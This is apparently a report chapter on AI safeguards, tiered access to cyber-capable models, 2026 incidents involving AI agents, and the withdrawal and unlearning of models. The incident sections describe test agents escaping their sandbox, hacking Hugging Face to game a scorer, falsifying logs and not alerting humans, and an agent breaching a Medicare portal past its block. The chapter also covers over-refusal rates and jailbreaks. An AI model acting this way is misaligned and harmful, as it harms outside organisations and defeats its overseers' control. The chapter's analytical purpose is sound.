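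These safeguards do well in tests of how much they catch. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale in its test of recognising harmful cyber requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its cyber rules, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve of these requests still got past Astra's own refusals, although OpenAI has classifiers and other checks behind them. The requests that get through matter more if attackers can keep trying.

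The companies ran most of these tests themselves. Anthropic also commissioned two outside organisations to look for weaknesses in Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and reported no evidence of a critical weakness. It describes the safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to get round.

Safeguards against harmful uses of AI also affect honest users. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that the model's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Harmful sessions may be far rarer than that. If the safeguards intervened in 400 of 10,000 sessions and only 10 of the 10,000 were harmful, at least 390 interventions would affect people who were doing nothing wrong.

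Specialists suffer most because their ordinary work can look like an attack. Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's security group X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" if they touched on cybersecurity, SC Media reported. The founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. Losing customers gives a developer a reason to loosen its safeguards, even if it has not got better at telling good requests from bad.

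Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it thought the alternative was delaying the whole model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related interventions by about 85 per cent in the company's testing. People could then ask about their laboratory results or study biology with far fewer interruptions. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. The new classifier could distinguish a student's question from advanced research, but it is harder to distinguish beneficial research from harmful research, because somebody making a live vaccine has to grow the same pathogen an attacker would.

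The cyber safeguards improved too, though the numbers are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 per cent fewer cyber interventions per session for users of its programming tool than under Fable 5's earlier safeguards. Part of the reduction came about because Anthropic now lets ordinary users search for flaws in software, so a fall in interventions does not by itself prove that a classifier makes fewer mistakes.

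Safeguards can improve without blocking more legitimate work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI warned before the release that Astra's checks might block legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Giving different users different access

A request's purpose is often unclear, so developers also consider who is making it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and offers it only to people and organisations it has vetted. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 does about as well on cyber tasks as the older Claude Opus 4.8, because such tests consistently triggered its classifiers, which passed the work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic inferred this from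 the classifiers' behaviour and did not publish separate scores. If the inference is right, a developer can give an ability to one group of users and withhold most of it from everyone else without building a second model.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access that the company introduced in October 2026. Individuals can apply for only one of them, Defense Access. For another, Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review every organisation together. Anthropic considers whether it can confirm applicants' identities, what work they do and whether someone could force them to share their access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

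OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has a tier called Blue for most defenders and one called Red for more specialised work, such as testing whether a flaw is really exploitable. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often its models completed advanced cyber requests of the kind that both defenders and attackers make:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
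|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removes the outside screening but made almost no difference on these requests, because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused them. To serve specialists, OpenAI had to train another version of the model. Developers can therefore vary access more easily when the safeguard is a separate program than when it is trained into the model. They can also combine the two kinds of safeguard, and OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk.

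OpenAI applied the same approach to Astra's most advanced cyber functions in September 2026. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the released version could do defensive work such as checking code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, or ways of using a flaw to attack. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of testers had full access, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the companies.

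Vetting confirms people's identities more reliably than it predicts their behaviour. An employee of an approved company may misuse its access, or a thief may take over an account. The risk of theft is one reason OpenAI began requiring individual Daybreak users to have physical security keys. Vetting also excludes honest people. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only certain American organisations could use it, so a hospital in Kenya with the same need for protection had to rely on weaker tools. These schemes give developers, and in some cases the US government, much of the control that people usually attribute to the user.

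### Why cybersecurity is the hardest case

Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software, and their work may be identical until they find one. The defender then repairs the flaw, while the attacker uses it to break in. Few honest people need to grow a dangerous pathogen, but every organisation that writes software needs to find its flaws, so an AI developer that blocked this work would turn away a huge number of legitimate users.

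Anthropic tries to divide cybersecurity work by whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. An earlier version of its help page separated activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from risky ones that defenders also need, such as exploiting a flaw to test a system. Fable 5.1's rules let ordinary users search for flaws in source code, which programmers write and read, but not in compiled programs, which computers run, because attackers often have only the compiled version.

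The rule is sensible but imperfect. Attackers can download the source code of open-source software, which many companies run. A hospital that buys a program without its source code may also have good reason to check the compiled version. The rule probably shifts the balance toward defenders without fully separating them from attackers.

Anthropic's decision to allow searches for software flaws but block exploits has better support. The company tested its models on about 830 starting points in open-source projects, asking them to find a flaw and exploit it as far as they could. Mythos 5.1 found something in 78.7 per cent of trials, much the same as Mythos 5 (80.0 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (79.4 per cent). But it reached the highest level of exploitation 17 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. In another test, on a version of Firefox with some defences removed, Mythos 5.1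 built a full exploit in 245 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131.

Blocking exploits therefore withholds the skill that differs most between these models, while users keep a skill they could already get from Opus 5. But defenders also lose working exploits, which prove that a flaw is serious and so help a company with hundreds of reported flaws decide what to repair first.

Several results from 2026 show how much defenders have gained from AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a review in which ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, used AI models to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 per cent of them. Poland's cybersecurity response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, then confirmed that the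 manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed.

In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model for the Red tier. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reported that the model had found at least 81 unknown flaws in Firefox. Press accounts differ on its work on Linux, a widely used operating system. CyberScoop described exploits for 948 flaws, while TechCrunch described patches for 948 potential issues at a cost of $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per issue, which is cheap if most of the issues were real.

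These results count only the flaws that defenders found, so they cannot be used to compare defenders with attackers. Attackers do not publish their discoveries, and the number of flaws matters less than who acts on them first. A better measure would compare how long owners take to install a fix with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw, before and after both had capable models. Records of break-ins would also help, because an attacker needs only one flaw to succeed, even if the defender has found hundreds.

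Restrictions may also hinder defenders more than attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. The size of that disadvantage depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones. If the lag is small, the limits mostly slow down people who obey them. If it is a year, vetted defenders have about a year to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar help, but this helps only if owners install the repairs in time.

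## Records of how AI is used, and of actions nobody ordered

The burden that safeguards place on honest users depends on what people ask AI systems to do. Trials cannot measure this because researchers choose the requests. Developers' logs are a better source, and companies have published several studies based on them since 2025.

### What people ask for

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic. Nearly 80 per cent were about practical guidance (such as tutoring or how-to advice), seeking information, or writing. Computer programming and self-expression each made up a small share. Writing was the main use at work. Use outside work grew faster than use at work, rising from 53 per cent of messages to more than 70 per cent. OpenAI, whose economists wrote the study with the Harvard economist David Deming,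 says the sample contained 1.5 million conversations. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time.

No human read the messages. Software sorted them into categories, and the researchers checked its accuracy on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, according to a summary by Grounding Page. The method follows one that Anthropic developed for its own model, Claude.

For its regular study, the Economic Index, Anthropic has Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user wanted help with work, education or private life, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, and whether the task succeeded (Anthropic, 2026). The autonomy question bears on the control claim because someone who hands over a whole task makes fewer of the decisions in it. But Claude is judging its own conversations, and it may call a task a success when the user later found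 a mistake. Anthropic added a survey of users to the June edition because, it acknowledges, it could not see Claude's effects outside the conversation (Anthropic, 2026).

These studies classify the topic of a request better than its purpose. They would probably count a fraudster's request for a polite letter from a bank as a request for help with writing. The ChatGPT study covers only consumers, and neither company's logs cover open-weight models.

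Rare misuse is especially hard to find this way. Suppose one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users wanted help with a serious crime. That would be 70,000 people a week, but if every user had one conversation, a sample of 1.5 million conversations would include only about 150 from these people. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent conversations would add about 15,000 false alarms. Usage studies are therefore good evidence that most people use AI for ordinary purposes, but they cannot show that the total harm is small.

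### What developers report about misuse

Reports of misuse describe cases that a developer has already identified as harmful. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

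People chose the targets, built the system that ran Claude, and posed as security testers to get its cooperation. They also approved the most important steps, such as which data to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people intervened at perhaps four to six points in each attack. Some of the login details Claude reported did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

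This case fits the control claim well. The attackers wanted to spy, and they did. Someone who selects the victim and approves the break-in controls the purpose, even if a machine does nine tenths of the work. AI reduced the labour the attackers needed, which matters because a shortage of skilled people had limited how many such attacks a group could run. Anthropic also had some control, since it closed the accounts and warned the victims, but only after some break-ins had succeeded.

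Other reports describe smaller groups and a wider range of crimes. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that one criminal had used Claude to extort money from at least 17 organisations. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Neither company can say how many others it missed. If a developer reports 10 cases one year and 20 the next, misuse may have doubled, or it may have stayed at 100 cases while the developer caught twice as many.

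Developers also decide which cases to publish and how much detail to give. A dramatic case can make a company look vigilant and its model capable, and the company may keep an embarrassing one private. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 contained too little technical evidence for anyone else to check it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 exercises in which an agent had to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that protect its public products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet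 access.

Some of the exercises may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the attack. Agents that could not solve an exercise looked for ways to cheat. They used an internal service for installing software as a message board, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

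The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of the total.

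Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Most of the agents were looking for information about the program that scored their answers, to help them make a false solution look genuine. The attack was useless even for that purpose, because the agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher. They carried on because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.

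In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. A few others refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came three days later and was about an attack by agents on the company's internal systems. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

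OpenAI then stopped the tests, but the attack on Hugging Face had already died down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR could not determine why so many ended at once. OpenAI reported shutting down the whole family of experimental models by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but an agent had also copied some private data into a public dataset, where other people could have downloaded it.

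METR's account also has limits. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, although METR says it knows of no important omissions beyond those it marks. The investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and it made mistakes in the analysis. The agents had also falsified entries in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The false entries METR found were all small and easy to spot, but a log is much less useful for control if the agent it describes can change it.

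### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during its own cybersecurity tests, breaking into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests were misconfigured and went back to April. A piece of malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

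Although the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked did suffer a break-in, the cause was misconfiguration, a human mistake, and correcting the settings could prevent a repeat. This case is therefore weaker evidence of machines escaping human control than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents got round restrictions that OpenAI had put in place.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In the third case, an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, blocked some of the agent's requests for information. The agent got around the block, read non-public statistics and parts of the website's internal files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence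 that the agent had reached patients' records.

Nobody in Australia noticed. Documents that the government released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes, give this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
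| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |

Taking the portal offline prevented another break-in through the same flaw but came far too late to stop this one. Officials rated the impact as low. The delay is more worrying than the damage, because a more serious breach could have been followed by the same delay. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

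Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and that its response "was not good enough". By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of training and test runs. A hundred affected organisations among a billion runs would be one for every 10 million runs, but a company that carries out billions of runs can still cause many incidents. The number of incidents may also differ from the number of organisations, since one attack can affect several, and OpenAI had not finished its review.

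### Nobody's choice, or a series of earlier choices

OpenAI itself describes the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The reports support this. METR examined the agents' instructions and reasoning, and found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. The people running the test wanted to make AI safer, and those who set the Medicare question wanted statistics. Both tests ended in a break-in, which counts against the idea that a tool is as good as its user.

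Poorly worded instructions do not fully explain the agents' actions either. Many agents correctly stated what they were allowed to do and then did something else. Some took their goals from other agents, and others gave up their own chance of passing the test to gather information for the group. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even without malice, the agents were outside human control, because they were using harmful means to pursue a harmless purpose that nobody had chosen.

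But the same reports trace the attack to decisions people made. OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded the main model for cheating. The company also gave the model exercises without checking that they had solutions, and ran the test without its usual safeguards. It had software that could monitor agents' reasoning for signs of danger, but did not use it on these tests.

People at OpenAI also had several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff traced an alert to agents in an ExploitGym test, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the software service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later.

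These warnings affect how much OpenAI could have foreseen. In early May, it might reasonably have claimed it could not foresee agents organising themselves in this way. By the end of June, some of its staff had seen them do it, although the managers responsible for the response in July did not understand what the messages meant. The company as a whole had enough information to postpone the tests, but that information had not reached the people who could have postponed them.

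It is less certain that the missing safeguards would have been enough. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make such behaviour over 100 times less likely. But it based these estimates on tests it ran after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave 7 attackers out of 700. That might be too many, because a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with all the others.

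The independent evidence that nobody ordered the attack is better than the independent evidence about why it happened. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the safeguards worked, so most of the evidence for the earlier human failures comes from OpenAI. Its admissions are credible because they are embarrassing, but a company also benefits from describing a problem as one it knows how to fix. The Decoder reported that METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause.

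The September incident that led OpenAI to announce its wider pause partly tested those remedies. It happened after the company had tightened its controls, so the first fixes were not enough. But OpenAI stopped the affected run itself, whereas in July it learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face only after the attack was over.

Together, the records support a limited version of the control claim, that developers could have prevented these incidents by acting on what they knew. They refute the simpler version, that good intentions lead to good uses. To prevent the next incident, developers would have to recognise a danger that may look quite different.

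### Causing harm, stopping it and answering for it

People who disagree about these incidents often mean different things by "control". Being a cause of an incident is not enough to count as controlling it. OpenAI was a cause of the attack on Hugging Face, since the attack would not have happened without its models and its test, but so were the people who wrote exercises with no solution and the users who left their Hugging Face credentials where anyone could find them.

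People can stop something only if they learn about it in time. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could have disconnected its portal at any time in June, but it didn't know it had a reason to. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI had the best opportunity to intervene because it had the authority to stop its tests and more of the relevant information.

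Even someone who is watching may not be able to act in time. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would have been quick enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days. The Medicare breach happened between about four and five in the morning, so half an hour might have been too long. Actions this fast have to be controlled by restrictions already in place or by automatic shutdown, which OpenAI says it is working towards.

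A company can be liable for harm it could not have stopped, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite. Criminal law is harder to apply to these cases, because computer intrusion offences commonly require a person to have intended the access. Australia set up a taskforce to consider whether the Medicare breach broke the law and whether the law was adequate for AI, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

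The Australian cabinet has since accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that AI companies would have to disclose misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately, and that a new regulator would evaluate models independently and could impose penalties. The government will also consider changing the criminal law. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

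OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting. Such a rule would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare breach and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI had not yet found the breach. In October OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents, using its own AI models, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

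## What happens when AI systems are withdrawn

When OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it could shut down the models involved because they were running on its own computers. Withdrawal is much harder when other people have copies of a model. Even after a complete withdrawal, people may lack skills they had before the system arrived, or have records they can no longer trust.

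### Recalling a model

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can switch it off and on again, but nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people who download a file pass it on to others without a central server that could be shut down. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

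Meta tried to limit the damage with copyright law. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, a firm acting for the company asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a repository that helped people download LLaMA. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories because the firm had said that most copies of the first one also infringed. This made the model harder to find but did not affect copies on private computers. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, and allowed many commercial uses, which left little reason to pursue the older model.

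Some commentators expected criminals to use LLaMA for more sophisticated spam, but it is hard to know how much harm the leak did because most private use goes unrecorded.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees both a benefit and a danger in the permanence of published weights. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, users can rely on an open-weight model because no company can change it or take it away.

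### How long a withheld ability stays withheld

A developer that keeps its weights secure can withhold its model indefinitely, but others may still gain access to the same abilities if another developer publishes a model that is just as good. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a general index, and its *Open-weight models* includes a later estimate for cybersecurity alone.

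| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

For its 2026 estimate, AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with up to five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated computer networks, including one that required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so these results don't show that either model could break into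 a well-protected company.

Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the October figure is not evidence that the gap has widened again. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported a similar finding from a joint British and American test of a later open-weight model. These findings are compatible with a lag of only a few months, because when the leading models improve quickly, a model half a year behind them can be far less capable.

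Published scores may also make the lag look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, possibly because developers can tune models to tests they have seen. If the same is true of Epoch's general index, its four-month lag would be closer to eight months.

These estimates suggest that vetted defenders have about half a year to use a restricted model before attackers can download something comparable. But AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models whose advances in April 2026 were among the largest it had seen.

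Once an open-weight model catches up, price and safeguards are unlikely to hold attackers back for long. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

Half a year is also less time than it sounds if software owners are slow to install fixes. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, a later version of Z.ai's model, could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

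### Taking GPT-4o away from its users

Withdrawing a hosted model is technically easy, but OpenAI found it hard to keep one withdrawn. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint about the launch. Sam Altman announced the model's return after 72 hours of protest, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*.

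OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 after two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that it had since made newer models' personalities more adjustable, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

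That percentage understates the remaining demand. Most people use ChatGPT without paying, so they could not have chosen GPT-4o. Even so, 0.1 per cent of the 700 million users ChatGPT had reached in 2025 would be 700,000 people. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, which the company said it was not changing at that time. However, VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* had reported that this access would end too.

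*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) identifies two main reasons for the #Keep4o protest. Some people had built their work around the model and became less productive without it. Others had grown attached to it as a companion and described grief and betrayal. People also objected to having the choice taken from them, which turned individual complaints into a campaign about fairness.

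*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted tens of thousands of posts by theme. About 30 per cent were about people's experience of GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and about 11 per cent were about organising the protest. Another theme was how OpenAI handled the change, including how much notice it gave and whether the replacement was ready. Posts from a protest overrepresent the most upset users, so neither study can show what a typical user lost.

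OpenAI could reverse its first withdrawal of GPT-4o within days because it still had the weights. It did not reverse the second, which came after six months in which it had improved the alternatives and most users had switched. A company that needed to remove a dangerous model could not offer such a long transition. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), GPT-4o was known for being complacent and eager to please, a trait that can make a model both popular and bad for some of its users.

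### An export order and a cancelled release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, on 12 June, the US government applied export controls to both. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce.

The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. As a result, people the order did not cover also lost access.

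The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, attackers could still get this particular ability from other models despite the suspension. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can check it by running the same models.

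The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the company's settlement with the administration a fragile truce.

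This is good evidence that a government can have a leading hosted model switched off worldwide within a day, but weaker evidence that it could keep one off. Fable 5 was too new for many customers to have come to depend on it, and they still had Anthropic's older models.

In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a model before release avoids the problems OpenAI had with GPT-4o, because no customers have organised their work around it. But a model can still do harm before release, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did during internal tests. OpenAI could also release Astra later, if it came to trust the model or if competition made waiting too expensive.

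### Public systems that governments cancelled

Governments were withdrawing automated systems before AI companies began retiring chatbots. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) documents 61 cases in which authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand paused or cancelled a system that helped officials make decisions or made decisions in their place. More than half were in policing and law, and 12 were meant to detect fraud in welfare and benefits.

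Authorities cancelled 31 of the 61 systems after putting them into use, 9 after a trial and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, that seem to have come before any use, although Redden and colleagues caution that some of the police forces may already have tried it.

Most cancellations had more than one cause. These were the most common:

| Reason | Number of systems |
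|---|---|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical reporting in the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Intervention by politicians | 8 |

Outside pressure mattered most once a system was running. Of the 31 systems that authorities cancelled after use, 17 had faced critical media coverage and 18 had faced a government review or a legal challenge. Redden and colleagues found that most governments do not tell the public where they use such systems. This probably delays many cancellations, because a person who never learns that a computer helped to refuse a claim is unlikely to go to court or to a journalist.

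Los Angeles police used the crime-prediction program PredPol from 2009 to 2020, and the Dutch government used the welfare-fraud detection system SyRI from 2014 to 2020. In both cases the authorities could have switched the system off at any time, but it took years to establish that something was wrong and get someone with authority to act.

Australia could undo only some of the effects of its "Robodebt" scheme after cancelling it. From 2016 the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment from people who seemed to have been overpaid. The method produced false debts for people whose earnings varied through the year. After stopping it in 2019, the government agreed to refund about A$721 million. But a royal commission later heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

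Robodebt and some other systems on the list relied on simple arithmetic rather than a trained model, so the cases are better evidence about how governments correct mistakes than about AI itself. Redden and colleagues also had no inventory of all the systems in use, because most governments do not keep one. They found their cases by asking experts and searching public documents, so they could easily have missed quiet cancellations and harmful systems that are still running.

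### Removing one person's data

A person who wants their data removed from an AI system may not need the whole model withdrawn. European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation delete their personal data. Deleting a row from a database is easy because its location is known. The data's effect on a trained model is not stored in one place, because each training example slightly changes a very large number of weights, and later examples change the same weights again.

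The only certain way to remove the influence of data from a model is to train the model again without it, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper way. A developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate small model on each part and combines their answers. To delete one person's record, the developer has to retrain only one of the 20 models, about 5 per cent of the work. But each model learns from much less data, so this suits simple classifiers better than large language models.

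Most research on unlearning in language models therefore focuses on approximate methods. The developer trains the finished model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted information, while trying not to damage anything else. It is hard to tell whether the model has lost the information or only stopped repeating it.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested whether models that had supposedly forgotten a set of facts still held them in their weights. They retrained the models on some of the facts and asked about the others. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. The retraining had not included the answers to those questions, so most of the information must still have been in the weights.

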